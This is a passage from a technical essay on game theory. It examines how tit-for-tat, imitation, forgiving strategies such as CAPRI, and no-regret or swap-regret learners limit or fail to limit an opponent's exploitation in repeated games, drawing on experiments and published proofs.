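To find the mixture, an agent must know the size of every payoff difference, whereas imitate-if-better only requires knowing who earned more. If each estimated payoff is within ε of the truth, an opponent may gain up to 2ε a round against the estimated mixture. An opponent may gain at the same rate against tit-for-tat when the estimates wrongly suggest a potential game. The agent must also observe both players' payoffs, or calculate them from the actions, to know when the opponent has used up its budget.

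The guarantee holds only on average. In the C/D/E game, a single round against the mixture can move the lead by 5 points in one direction or 4 in the other, and these movements accumulate. Against an opponent that always plays D, the lead after 10,000 rounds has a standard deviation of about 387 points (the square root of 15 × 10,000). If the game has no last round and the opponent can stop whenever it likes, it can wait until luck has put it as far ahead as it wants. Tit-for-tat in a potential game doesn't have this weakness, because its limit holds after every round of every possible game.

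The mixture protects the agent only if its choices are unpredictable. An opponent that can reconstruct the agent's random numbers, for example from a known seed, can win at least 3 points every round, as it could against a predictable policy.

The agent also gives up some of its own earnings. If the opponent plays E forever after the budget runs out, both players average 1 point. The agent could guarantee its security level of 12/7, or about 1.71, by playing C with probability 4/7 and E with probability 3/7, but an opponent that plays D against that mixture pulls ahead by 8/7 of a point a round. As in chicken, the agent can't guarantee both its security level and a limit on the opponent's lead. Harsher punishment can also reduce the agent's earnings. By playing D with probability 3/7 and E with probability 4/7, the agent can hold the opponent to 12/7 instead of 2.25, but the opponent can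 earn that amount by playing E, which leaves the agent with nothing.

Finally, the policy never restores cooperation. It could be changed to cooperate again whenever the opponent's lead falls back within the budget. *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas* (2024) tests a similar policy, Cumulative Reciprocity, which defects only while the opponent's defections outnumber the player's own by more than a set margin. This is safe in the prisoner's dilemma because each excess defection adds 5 points to the opponent's lead, so the margin works as a budget, and the opponent has to give points back before the agent cooperates again.

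In the C/D/E game the repair fails because the opponent's lead can shrink by chance. Suppose the opponent always plays D and the agent has a budget of zero. Whenever the lead falls to zero or below, the agent cooperates and the opponent takes another 5 points. This makes up for the opponent's bad luck, but nothing similar makes up for the agent's. The expected lead therefore grows without limit, roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, and reaches about 300 points after 10,000 rounds. The average gap per round still shrinks towards zero, so a designer who cares only about long-run averages could accept this version.

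The opponent can't regain the agent's cooperation by deliberately giving up its lead either. Every action has an expected gain of zero against the mixture, so no action reliably reduces the lead. To change that, the agent would have to play something that beats one action and loses to another, and the opponent could then choose the action that wins. Tit-for-tat can safely let an opponent give back its gains in the prisoner's dilemma because it defects while it waits, and no action beats defection.

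A designer can instead fix the length of the punishment. Playing the mixture for three rounds after each defection is enough to deter an opponent that wants points. If the opponent defects at every opportunity, it earns 5 once and then at most 2.25 in each of the next three rounds. That averages about 2.94 per round, slightly less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating. With only two rounds of punishment, the average would be 3.17, and defecting would earn more than cooperating. But an opponent that wants to be ahead can accept the small loss and extend its lead by 5 points every four rounds without limit, so the agent is still a partner, in the terms used earlier, but no longer a rival.

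The agent can limit its opponent's lead by forgiving a fixed number of times, n, and then punishing permanently. Its expected deficit is then at most 5(n + 1) points, so each additional chance to resume cooperation raises this maximum by 5.

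## Allowing for mistakes, more players, unequal roles and changing states

The theorem about tit-for-tat covers an agent that copies without error, faces one opponent whose role is interchangeable with its own, and plays the same stage game in every round. Its limit applies to the plain running total of payoffs. Few real interactions meet all of these conditions. Some of the conditions can be dropped with little effect on the result, but dropping others requires a different policy or a different definition of exploitation.

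### Failed copies

In a potential game, the opponent's gains cancel because the agent's next action is as strong as the opponent's last one. If the agent means to copy x but plays y instead, the sum keeps an extra term f(x) − f(y), which is at most W, the largest one-round difference. After n failed copies,

opponent's lead ≤ (n + 1)W.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates when it should have defected can lose up to 5 points relative to its opponent. The opposite mistake can only help its relative score. If 1% of its actions fail, it therefore loses at most 0.05 points a round on average, on top of the original 5 points. An opponent that always defects inflicts this maximum loss, so its expected lead grows by about 500 points over 10,000 rounds. Switching to another policy wouldn't prevent this, because even an agent that tries to defect in every round cooperates by accident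 1% of the time and loses the same amount.

Misreading the opponent's last action has the same effect as failing to copy it, and Ueda notes that tit-for-tat generally stops equalising payoffs when players make such errors. The figure of 0.05 assumes that errors happen at random. An opponent that can make its defections look like cooperation gains 5 points each time it does so, so the designer has to check whether the opponent can influence what the agent sees. The opponent's own mistakes can't raise the limit, because the theorem already covers any sequence of actions by the opponent.

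Tit-for-tat doesn't use payoffs, so noise in them doesn't affect its moves, but it can mislead an agent that uses imitate-if-better. *Beatable Imitation in Symmetric Games with Perturbed Payoffs* (Tsakas, 2014) shows that arbitrarily small random changes in payoffs can make imitate-if-better a money pump in games where it is otherwise safe. In one such game, the actions are L, M and H. H beats L by 2 points, and every other pair ties. Without noise, an agent that reaches H stays there. With noise, the opponent can play M until a chance fluctuation makes M look better than H and the agent copies it, then play L until the agent copies that in the same way, and then play H to take 2 points. If the noise favours each side equally often, this takes five rounds on average, however small the noise is.

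### Retaliation between two copies

Rare mistakes barely change how far an opponent can get ahead of tit-for-tat, but they can greatly reduce what two tit-for-tat players earn together. If one of them defects by accident, they take turns exploiting each other, as they do when only one of them opens with defection. This continues until another mistake either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection.

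To find the long-run average, we can follow a single action as it passes between the players. The second player copies the first player's action from round 1 in round 2, the first player copies it back in round 3, and so on. Two such chains run side by side. Each one switches between cooperation and defection whenever a mistake occurs, so in the long run it spends half its time on each. The chains are independent, which makes all four outcomes equally common, and each player averages

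(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

The error rate affects only how soon this happens. If both players start by cooperating and 1% of actions go wrong, the expected payoff per round falls to about 2.7 after 35 rounds and 2.4 after 100. With one error in a million actions, the decline takes much longer, but it ends at the same average.

### Forgiving some defections

Generous tit-for-tat fixes this by sometimes cooperating after a defection. Suppose it forgives one defection in three. When two copies start retaliating against each other, each defection has a one-in-three chance of being the last. But against an opponent that always defects, the agent cooperates in a third of the rounds, so the opponent averages 5/3 + 2/3 = 2.33 points a round and the agent only 0.67. The opponent's lead grows by 5/3 of a point a round, although the opponent would earn more, 3 points a round, by cooperating.

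The table compares several rates of forgiveness. Only the second column includes errors.

| Share of defections forgiven | Average of two copies with 1% errors | Growth of a constant defector's lead per round | Opponent's average if it defects every other round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 0 | 2.50 |
| One in ten | 2.91 | 0.50 | 2.65 |
| One in four | 2.96 | 1.25 | 2.88 |
| One in three | 2.97 | 1.67 | 3.00 |

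The agent can forgive at most one defection in three without making defection profitable. At that rate, an opponent that alternates between defection and cooperation earns exactly as much as one that always cooperates. A designer has little reason to forgive that often, because forgiving one defection in ten already restores most of the lost cooperation, and a constant defector's lead over the agent then grows less than a third as fast as it would at one in three.

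Forgiveness can also depend on the opponent's record. Knight and colleagues describe a tournament program by Otto Borufsen that checks the opponent's cooperation rate every 25 rounds and continues or stops forgiving based on the result.

### Friendly rivals

A policy that forgives at random no longer limits how far the other player can get ahead. Murase and Baek call a policy a friendly rival if it remains both a partner and a rival when players occasionally make mistakes. No deterministic policy that remembers only the last round qualifies. A supercomputer search found about 7 trillion friendly rivals among the deterministic policies that remember three rounds, or roughly one in 2.6 million.

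They singled out one that people can follow, named CAPRI after its five rules:

- **Cooperate** after steady mutual cooperation.
- **Accept** punishment after defecting by mistake, by continuing to cooperate.
- **Punish** the other player's defection from mutual cooperation by defecting once, then cooperate again.
- **Recover** cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection.
- In every **other** case, defect.

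If one of two CAPRI players defects by accident, it earns 5 points and the other earns nothing. In the next round it cooperates while the other defects, which reverses the payoffs. Both players remember that the defection has been punished, so they cooperate from the third round on. A tit-for-tat player would have retaliated against the punishment. An opponent that defects on purpose and then accepts its punishment earns the same as the agent, 5 points over two rounds, instead of the 6 it would have earned by cooperating. If it keeps defecting, the fifth rule applies. Murase and Baek note that an opponent could repeatedly exploit an agent that recovered in the same way but remembered only two rounds.

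CAPRI defects after any history its rules don't list, so against an unfamiliar policy it is closer to grim trigger than to tit-for-tat. Its guarantee holds only as the error rate approaches zero. If it accidentally cooperates with a constant defector, it loses 10 points, because the fourth rule makes it cooperate once more before it returns to defection. The fifth rule relies on defection being an action that nothing beats, so it would not protect an agent in the C/D/E game.

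Whether a population would arrive at such policies depends on how it is organised. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2023) found in simulations that friendly rivals played a minor role when everyone interacted with everyone else, since being either a partner or a rival was usually good enough. Friendly rivals became dominant when players competed inside small groups but could also copy successful strategies from other groups. A player who falls behind is at a disadvantage within the group, while a group that doesn't cooperate does badly compared with other groups.

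### Discounting

Suppose each round counts for δ times as much as the one before, where δ is less than 1. Let Lₜ be the opponent's undiscounted lead after round t. The discounted lead in an endless game is then

(1 − δ)(L₀ + δL₁ + δ²L₂ + …).

The weights 1 − δ, (1 − δ)δ, (1 − δ)δ² and so on add up to 1, so the discounted lead is a weighted average of the leads after each round. If none of those leads exceeds W, their average can't either. The limit for tit-for-tat in potential games is therefore the same with discounting. The same argument applies to any other policy that limits the lead after every round. It also applies to a game that continues with probability δ after each round, where the formula gives the expected final lead.

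The early rounds matter more, however. If the prisoner's dilemma continues with probability 0.9 after each round, it lasts ten rounds on average. A constant defector finishes 5 points ahead of a tit-for-tat agent that opens with cooperation, or half a point per expected round. In an endless game without discounting, the gap in average payoffs would vanish.

The argument also requires that later rounds never count for more than earlier ones. Otherwise, an opponent could give points back when they are worth little and take them when they are worth a lot.

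### More than two players

Duersch and colleagues proved their theorem for two players and left games with more players to further research. With several opponents, the agent needs a rule for whom to copy. Ueda defines a class of symmetric games, for any number of players, in which suitable rules exist. He calls a game unexploitable if every set of actions contains one that never earns its player less than any other player, as long as everyone chooses from that set. For two players, this means the game has no generalized rock-paper-scissors set.

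The simplest example is a public goods game. Suppose each of four players can contribute 10 points to a pool, which doubles the contributions and divides the result equally among all four. If everyone contributes, each player gains 10 points. If one holds back, it gains 15 points and the others gain 5. A player who holds back always finishes the round 10 points ahead of one who contributes.

An agent using Ueda's strategy for this game contributes only if all the other players contributed in the previous round. With two players, this is tit-for-tat. No opponent can lead the agent by more than 10 points, because once a player has held back while the agent contributed, the agent won't contribute again until that player has contributed in a round when the agent did not. This limit applies to each opponent separately, so opponents can't exceed it by coordinating.

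The strategy is fragile in other ways. One player who never contributes keeps the agent from contributing, even if everyone else does. Mistakes are also more damaging than in the two-player game, where a single mistake leaves two tit-for-tat players taking turns holding back. If three players all follow the strategy and one holds back by accident, that player contributes in the next round but the other two hold back. Each of the three has then seen someone else hold back, so nobody contributes again unless all three do so by mistake.

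A friendly rival in this game faces a problem that doesn't arise between two players. When one player defects, a third may be unable to tell whether it is punishing someone's mistake or attacking the group. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, solve this by having everyone count each player's defections since the last round in which all cooperated. Those who have defected most cooperate and accept punishment, while the others defect until the counts are equal. If one of three players defects by mistake, the other two each defect once, which brings all three counts to one, and cooperation resumes.

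Their strategy recovers from any combination of up to n − 1 mistakes among n players, but it needs a memory of 2n − 1 rounds, which is five rounds for three players and 19 for ten. Every friendly rival needs a memory of at least n rounds.

Having a potential is no longer enough to protect an imitator. As Ueda points out, the Cournot game with several firms is a potential game, yet its players can beat an agent that copies the best-paid firm whenever that firm earned more than it did. Suppose there are three firms, the price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Firms A and B can work together as follows:

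| | Imitator | Firm A | Firm B | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output in the first round** | 0 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 55 |
| Profit | 0 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 | |
| **Output in the second round** | 22.5 | 0 | 68 | 9.5 |
| Profit | −11.25 | 0 | −34 | |

In the second round, firm B produces so much that the price falls below cost, so the firm that produces nothing earns the most. The imitator copies that firm and stops producing, and the cycle starts again with A and B swapping places. One opponent alone couldn't do this, because the firm that overproduces loses more than the imitator.

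### Imitating a player in another group

Copying a colleague in a separate market, as Alice copies Bob in the earlier example, rarely guarantees the imitator as much as the colleague earns. Ueda found that adding some exploration can help. Suppose Alice has three actions. The first always earns 1 point, while the second and third earn either 1 or −1 depending on her competitor. If she and Bob both choose the second action, and it earns 1 against his competitor but −1 against hers, she loses to Bob by 2 points in every round. Copying him doesn't help, because she is already choosing the same action. Now suppose that after each loss she has a 1% chance of trying one of the three actions at random instead of copying him. Each loss then gives her a 1 in 300 chance of picking the first action, after which she never loses to Bob again. On average she loses at most 300 rounds, or 600 points, before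 that happens.

This requires an action that earns the highest possible payoff whatever anyone else does. Ueda calls games with such payoffs "almost nonsense situations" but argues that the result is useful when a player doesn't yet know which action that is.

### Unequal roles

In matching pennies the two players want opposite outcomes, so copying does not protect the agent. An opponent who knows that the agent will repeat the opponent's last move can win every round, whichever role the agent has. If each round transfers 1 point from the loser to the winner, the opponent's lead grows by 2 points a round. The agent can protect itself only by choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability.

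Comparing the players' payoffs may not show whether one is exploiting the other, even when they have a shared interest. Suppose the agent can do a favour that gives its counterpart 4 points, the counterpart can do one in return that gives the agent 2 points, and whoever does a favour loses 1 point. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Counterpart helps | Counterpart refuses |
|---|---|---|
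| **Agent helps** | 1, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **Agent refuses** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is an exact potential game, because helping always costs the helper 1 point. Yet if a tit-for-tat agent and its counterpart always help each other, the counterpart's lead grows by 2 points a round without limit. Nobody has misbehaved, and the agent earns more than it would without the exchange. The agent could equalise the payoffs against a counterpart that always helps only by refusing 40% of the time. Both would then average 1.4 points a round, and their joint payoff would fall from 4 to 2.8. The two players' payoffs may also not be in comparable units. Doubling the numbers for one player changes the lead but not that player's incentives.

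Requirements that compare each player with its own alternatives still make sense here. Tit-for-tat protects the agent's security level of 0 in the long run, because after each favour that the counterpart doesn't return, the agent receives one before it helps again. The counterpart has no reason to refuse to help, because it would get 4 points once and then nothing, instead of 3 points a round. The payoff table doesn't determine which division of the gains is fair, so the designer must decide that.

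If the players take turns in the two roles, a limit on the lead becomes meaningful again. The agent can copy what the opponent did when it last held the agent's current role. In an exact potential game, the opponent's lead over a pair of rounds splits into terms that each depend on one player's action in one role. These terms cancel from one turn in a role to the next, as the strengths do in a symmetric game. In the game with favours, the opponent can gain at most 5 points by refusing in one role and 3 in the other, so it can never get more than 8 points ahead.

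### Changing stakes and states

In many interactions, what the players can gain changes from round to round, sometimes because of what they did earlier. Ueda leaves the success of imitation in such games as an open problem, but a simple case shows what can go wrong. Suppose two players alternate between the usual prisoner's dilemma and one in which every payoff is a fifth as large:

| Round | Stakes | Opponent | Tit-for-tat | Opponent's gain |
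|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Defects | Cooperates | 5 |
| 2 | Low | Cooperates | Defects | −1 |
| 3 | High | Defects | Cooperates | 5 |
| 4 | Low | Cooperates | Defects | −1 |

Tit-for-tat treats a low-stakes act of cooperation as fully making up for a high-stakes defection, so it loses 4 points every two rounds. Each round on its own is an exact potential game.

The agent can avoid this by keeping a separate memory for each kind of round and copying what the opponent did the last time the stakes were the same. The gains then cancel within each kind, and the opponent's lead is at most 5 + 1 = 6 points. This works however the stakes change, even if the opponent controls them. But the limit grows with the number of kinds, since the opponent can get ahead once in each. With a thousand kinds and a possible gain of 5 points in each, the limit is 5,000 points.

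Keeping score is better when defection is the strongest action in every situation. The agent cooperates whenever the opponent isn't ahead and defects otherwise. The opponent can then gain the points from at most one successful defection before it has to give them back, so its lead never exceeds 5 points in the example.

A stochastic game is a general model of this kind, in which the players' actions affect both their payoffs and the next state. Each player follows a policy, which chooses actions according to the current state. A Markov potential game is a stochastic game with a potential, a single function that changes by the same amount as any player's long-run payoff when that player switches policy. The game with alternating stakes is a Markov potential game, because the players can't affect the stakes and the potentials for the two kinds of round can be added together. Yet ordinary tit-for-tat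 is a money pump in it, so the theorem for repeated games doesn't extend to Markov potential games.

If actions affect the next state, the whole game may have no potential even when the game in each state has one. A player who changes its action also changes what happens in later states, and the value of that change can depend on the other player's policy in ways that no single function can represent for both players.

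Copying an opponent's defection can also do lasting damage when defection harms the environment. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation helps preserve a prosperous state. An agent that retaliates in such a game may match its opponent's payoff while both become poorer. When both agents were learning and gave enough weight to future payoffs, moderate exploration removed the outcome in which they settle on defection.

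### Cooperation that takes many steps

In some environments, no single action amounts to cooperating. In a game called Coins, a red player and a blue player move around a small grid and collect red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone, so an agent can't reciprocate just by copying the other player's last move.

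Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich adapted tit-for-tat to such games in *Maintaining Cooperation in Complex Social Dilemmas Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their agent works as follows:

1. Before play, it learns two policies by playing against itself, one that maximises the players' joint payoff and one that maximises its own.
2. During play, it starts with the cooperative policy. After each of the opponent's actions, it estimates how much the opponent gained compared with acting cooperatively, and adds this to a running total.
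3. When the total passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for long enough to cost the opponent more than it gained. Then it cooperates again.

They tested it in Coins and in a version of the video game Pong where a player who scored gained 1 point and the other player lost 2. The agents cooperated with copies of themselves, and an opponent did better by cooperating with them than by defecting.

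Like the fixed-length punishment in the C/D/E game, this removes the profit from defecting but doesn't stop an opponent that only wants to be ahead. The protection also depends on the learned estimates. An opponent that finds situations where the agent underestimates what a defection is worth can defect there without triggering a response.

Peysakhovich and Lerer then dealt with games in which the agent can't see everything the opponent does. In *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, also from 2017, the agent looks only at its own rewards. It cooperates as long as they stay above a threshold close to what mutual cooperation should bring, and otherwise plays selfishly. This removes the need to judge individual actions, but the agent can't tell an opponent's defection from bad luck. It also can't detect an opponent that takes more than its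 share but leaves the agent's rewards above the threshold.

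## Letting the cooperating agent learn

Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents do all their learning before they meet an opponent. A designer may want an agent to keep learning during play, for instance because nobody knows the payoffs in advance. The theorem about tit-for-tat doesn't cover such an agent, even in an exact potential game, because the opponent's gains cancel only if the agent always copies the opponent's previous move.

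Every round in which an updated policy doesn't copy the opponent counts as a failed copy and raises the limit on the opponent's lead. The opponent can't control random errors, but it can influence updates, because they depend on what the agent has seen, much of which the opponent produced. It can therefore choose moves that cause updates it will profit from later.

Suppose a prisoner's dilemma agent plays tit-for-tat but occasionally forgives a defection to find out how the opponent responds. If the opponent then cooperates, the agent becomes a little more forgiving, and if the opponent defects again, it becomes a little less forgiving. An opponent can exploit this by defecting now and then, always returning to cooperation at once, until the agent forgives three defections in four. If the opponent then defects in every round, its lead at first grows by 3.75 points a round. The agent gradually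 stops forgiving, but the opponent can make it forgiving again in the same way.

Learning does no harm if it doesn't change the copying rule. For example, an agent could learn which first move to use in its next match, and the usual limit would still hold within each match.

### People against learning programs

Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, tested how well people can exploit learning programs. This was the experiment that led to the research on unbeatable imitation, and the game was the earlier duopoly with a price floor. A total of 681 people played it for the first time, most of them online, and many came back for more. Each game lasted 40 rounds. The players knew that a computer program ran the other firm, but not which of five programs it was:

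- **Best response** chose the quantity that would have earned the most against the person's last quantity.
- **Fictitious play** did the same for the whole record of the person's past quantities.
- **Reinforcement learning** chose at random, favouring quantities close to those that had earned well before.
- **Trial and error** moved its quantity by 4 units each round, continuing in the same direction if its profit rose and turning back if it fell. It went the wrong way 20% of the time.
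- **Imitate-the-best** followed the imitate-if-better rule.

The experimenters added some noise to best response, fictitious play and imitation so that people couldn't easily work out the rule. The table shows the average quantities in the main online version.

| Program | People's average quantity | Program's average quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | 52.0 | 27.8 |
| Trial and error | 49.0 | 32.1 |
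| Fictitious play | 46.1 | 31.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.5 | 35.7 |
| Imitate-the-best | 46.4 | 48.4 |

In this game, the firm that produces more earns more, as long as the price stays above cost. People outearned every program except the one that imitated them, which earned slightly more than they did. The 50 people who played in a laboratory for money produced less on average, but the pattern was the same.

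The best-response program was easy to lead. If both firms produce 36 units, neither can gain by changing its quantity alone, and each earns 1,296 a round. But a person who always produces 54 gets the program to settle at 27. The person then earns 1,458 a round, the Stackelberg value of this game, and the program earns 729.

One player found something better, repeating the quantities 108, 70, 54 and 42 with slight variations. Without the noise, the cycle works like this:

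| Person | Program | Price | Person's profit | Program's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | 0 | −108 | −33 |
| 70 | 0 | 39 | 2,660 | 0 |
| 54 | 19 | 36 | 1,890 | 665 |
| 42 | 27 | 40 | 1,638 | 1,053 |
| **Total** | | | **6,080** | **1,685** |

The person averages 1,520 points a round. Flooding the market loses them only 108 points because of the price floor, and it drives the program out of the market for the next round. The person then takes large profits while the program slowly returns. In the comments after one game, they wrote "tricked him". The best possible cycle, 108, 68, 54 and 41, earns 1,522 a round, only two points more than this person averaged.

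Dürsch and colleagues also simulated an opponent that knew each program's next move and played the best reply to it, but ignored how its own move would affect later rounds. People who had played before earned more than this opponent did against the programs that used best response, trial and error, and reinforcement learning. They could do so only by influencing the programs' later moves.

The four beaten programs all judge a quantity by their own profit. When the other firm floods the market, producing less is the profitable reply, so they respond to aggression by cutting production. The imitation program looks at which firm earned more, and it answers a large quantity with a large quantity.

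That protected its relative payoff, but profits on both sides fell over the 40 rounds. First-time players earned less than half as much against imitation as against best response, trial and error or fictitious play, and even the best of them earned less than 1,296 a round. If both firms had produced the average quantities in the table, each would have earned a little over 600. Fictitious play earned less than its human opponents, but its profit settled at more than 1,000 a round, the highest of any program.

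Some people seem to have noticed that the imitator would copy restraint too. Only 1% of first-time players opened with low quantities against it, but 16% of repeat players did. But restraint doesn't last against a noisy imitator. Whenever noise pushes the imitator's quantity above the person's, the imitator earns more, so imitation doesn't bring its quantity back down.

People may also be more aggressive towards programs than towards each other. Their quantities averaged 33% above the equilibrium quantity against the programs, but about 9% below it in a similar experiment between human players.

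### Learning without regret

Best response and fictitious play are simple rules, and better learning algorithms exist. The standard requirement is no regret. An agent's regret after T rounds is

(total of the best single action against the opponent's actual moves) − (the agent's own total),

and a no-regret learner keeps this small relative to T, whatever the opponent does. Fictitious play doesn't. Hartline shows that no learner without randomness can, because an opponent that predicts each choice can make that choice the wrong one. One algorithm that succeeds is exponential weights, which chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with what the action would have earned so far. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and h, its expected regret per round is at most 2h√(ln k / T), given a suitable learning rate. In the prisoner's dilemma, that is about 0.08 points a round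 after 10,000 rounds.

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved that an opponent can always get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against such an agent, provided that the agent has no action that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats. The opponent commits to a suitable mixture of actions, and the agent learns the best reply. They also proved that the opponent can earn more than that against mean-based learners, which almost never play an action whose total payoff so far is clearly behind the best. Many common no-regret learners are mean-based, including exponential weights.

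Their proof uses the following game. The opponent chooses the row and its payoff comes first. The 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

| | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Mid | Agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent wants to play Bottom while the agent plays Right, but it can't profit from this with a fixed mixture. If the opponent plays Bottom more than half the time, the agent's best reply is Mid, and the opponent loses 2 points a round. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff is at most zero. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

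But the opponent can play Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and the agent always plays the action with the highest total so far. (Exponential weights would switch more gradually, with much the same result in a long game.)

| Rounds | Opponent | Agent | Opponent earns | Agent earns | Totals for Left, Mid and Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
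| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 | −450, 0, 0 |

The opponent averages 0.9 points a round in a game whose Stackelberg value is 0. Once the opponent switches to Bottom, the agent should play Mid, but Mid's record from the first 500 rounds is so poor that it doesn't catch up until the game is over.

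The agent has no regret, because it earned 0 in total and no single action played in every round would have earned more. But the opponent played Bottom in all 450 rounds in which the agent played Right, so Mid would have earned the agent a point each time. Its swap regret, which counts these missed points, is 450.

### Keeping a separate record for each action

A no-swap-regret learner avoids the trap because, as Hartline explains, it keeps a separate record of the rounds in which it played each action. When it switches from Left to Right, the record for Right is nearly empty, so Mid soon looks better than Right on that record and the opponent's plan fails.

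Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to build such a learner out of ordinary no-regret learners:

1. The agent runs one no-regret learner for each of its actions. The learner assigned to Right, for example, is responsible for the rounds in which the agent plays Right.
2. In each round, every learner recommends a mixture of actions. The agent finds probabilities that are consistent with these recommendations: if it picks a learner with these probabilities and follows its recommendation, it plays each action with the same probabilities.
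3. After the round, the agent reports all the payoffs to each learner, scaled by the probability of that learner's action.

Since no learner has regret over the rounds it is responsible for, the agent couldn't have gained by replacing any of its actions throughout.

To prove that this caps the opponent's payoff, we group the rounds by the agent's action. Within each group, the frequencies of the opponent's actions form a mixed strategy. If the agent's action is a best reply to that mixed strategy, the opponent's average payoff in the group can't exceed its Stackelberg value, by definition. Because the agent has no swap regret, its action is close to a best reply in every group that contains a significant share of the rounds.

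If the agent has only two actions, any no-regret learner is enough. The possible replacements are always playing the first action, always playing the second, and exchanging the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two replacements, so if neither of those would have helped, exchanging wouldn't have either.

Any no-regret learner therefore limits the opponent to the opponent's Stackelberg value in both chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. In chicken this limit doesn't protect the agent, and in the prisoner's dilemma the agent achieves it by giving up cooperation. Each time the agent cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, its regret relative to always defecting grows by at least 1 point. An agent using exponential weights is expected to cooperate in at most about 830 of 10,000 rounds. A tit-for-tat agent that cooperates with a cooperator for 10,000 rounds has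 a regret of 20,000 points. Regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed, so it doesn't count the cooperation that the agent would have lost by defecting.

An agent can also use a no-regret learner to limit the opponent's lead. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved that in games where the players' payoffs always add up to the same number, a no-regret learner holds the opponent to its Stackelberg value. Any symmetric game scored by relative payoff is such a game, and its value is zero. If the agent runs exponential weights on Δ instead of its own payoff, the opponent's expected lead can't exceed the agent's regret. In the C/D/E game, that limits the lead to about 2,100 points after 10,000 rounds. The agent doesn't need to know the payoffs in advance if it can work out after each round what every action would have earned. But the limit grows with the square root of the number of rounds,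 and the agent still doesn't learn to cooperate.

### Limits of the protection

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) proved the converse in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*. If a learner can end up with swap regret R over T rounds, there is a game in which an opponent can earn R/2 more than T times its Stackelberg value. So only no-swap-regret learners are safe in every game, although a learner with high swap regret may still be safe in the particular game a designer cares about.

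Adapting quickly doesn't make the agent unexploitable. *Online gradient descent* shifts the agent's mixture a little in each round towards whatever would have paid more, so old results don't slow it down as they do a mean-based learner. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) gives a game with three actions each in which an opponent averages 1/2 against this learner, more than the Stackelberg value of 1/3. The opponent changes its action whenever the agent's mixture reaches a single action, so the agent is always moving towards a reply that is about to become wrong.

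Finding the best sequence of moves against a given learner can be computationally hard, according to *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026). That gives the agent little protection in practice, because an opponent can exploit it without finding the best sequence. Playing Top and then Bottom is a simple plan, and the player who found the cycle against the best-response program had only a few 40-round games in which to find it.

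Even a no-swap-regret learner may take a long time to become safe. Hartline illustrates this with a small game, in which the opponent's payoff again comes first:

| | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, ε |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The opponent earns something only when it plays Up and the agent plays Left. Right is better for the agent whenever the opponent plays Up, so the Stackelberg value is 0. But the agent loses only ε by playing Left against Up. If its average swap regret is r, where r is at most ε, the opponent may earn up to r/ε a round. With ε = 0.01 and an average swap regret of 0.005, the opponent could earn 0.5 a round.

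For a learner with two actions and payoffs up to 1, the best general bound Hartline gives is 2√(2 ln 2 / T), where T is the number of rounds. The bound takes about 55,000 rounds to fall to 0.01. Until then, the guarantee doesn't rule out the opponent earning its maximum of 1 in every round. A particular learner may do much better than the bound, but a designer can't count on that in an interaction of a few hundred rounds.

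The guarantee also needs to be stronger if the agent has private information, such as how much an item is worth to it today. Mansour and colleagues show that running a separate no-swap-regret learner for each possible value doesn't always protect the agent, because an opponent can still gain from changing its behaviour over time. They define a stricter kind of regret, and keeping that regret low does protect the agent.

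Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, study games with several learning agents, such as sellers in a marketplace who each use their own learning algorithm. Even if every seller has no swap regret, the marketplace owner may be able to manipulate them jointly. If the sellers could share secret random numbers, they could act as a single learner and the two-player result would apply. Competitors usually can't share them, because they don't trust each other or because regulators restrict what they may share. Collina and colleagues designed algorithms that solve the problem without shared randomness, but these have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can do this in general, unless finding Nash equilibria is much easier than computer scientists believe.

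### High prices without threats

In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent that gets its Stackelberg value leaves the agent with only 1 point. In other games, both players can do well when the opponent gets its Stackelberg value. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make. Buyers will pay up to 1 and buy from whichever seller is cheaper. Competition would normally push the price towards zero.

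*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market where one seller deploys a no-regret learner and the other then looks for a profitable pricing strategy. It finds that the second seller can earn a constant share of the monopoly revenue by drawing its price from the same fixed distribution every round, without reacting to the learner.

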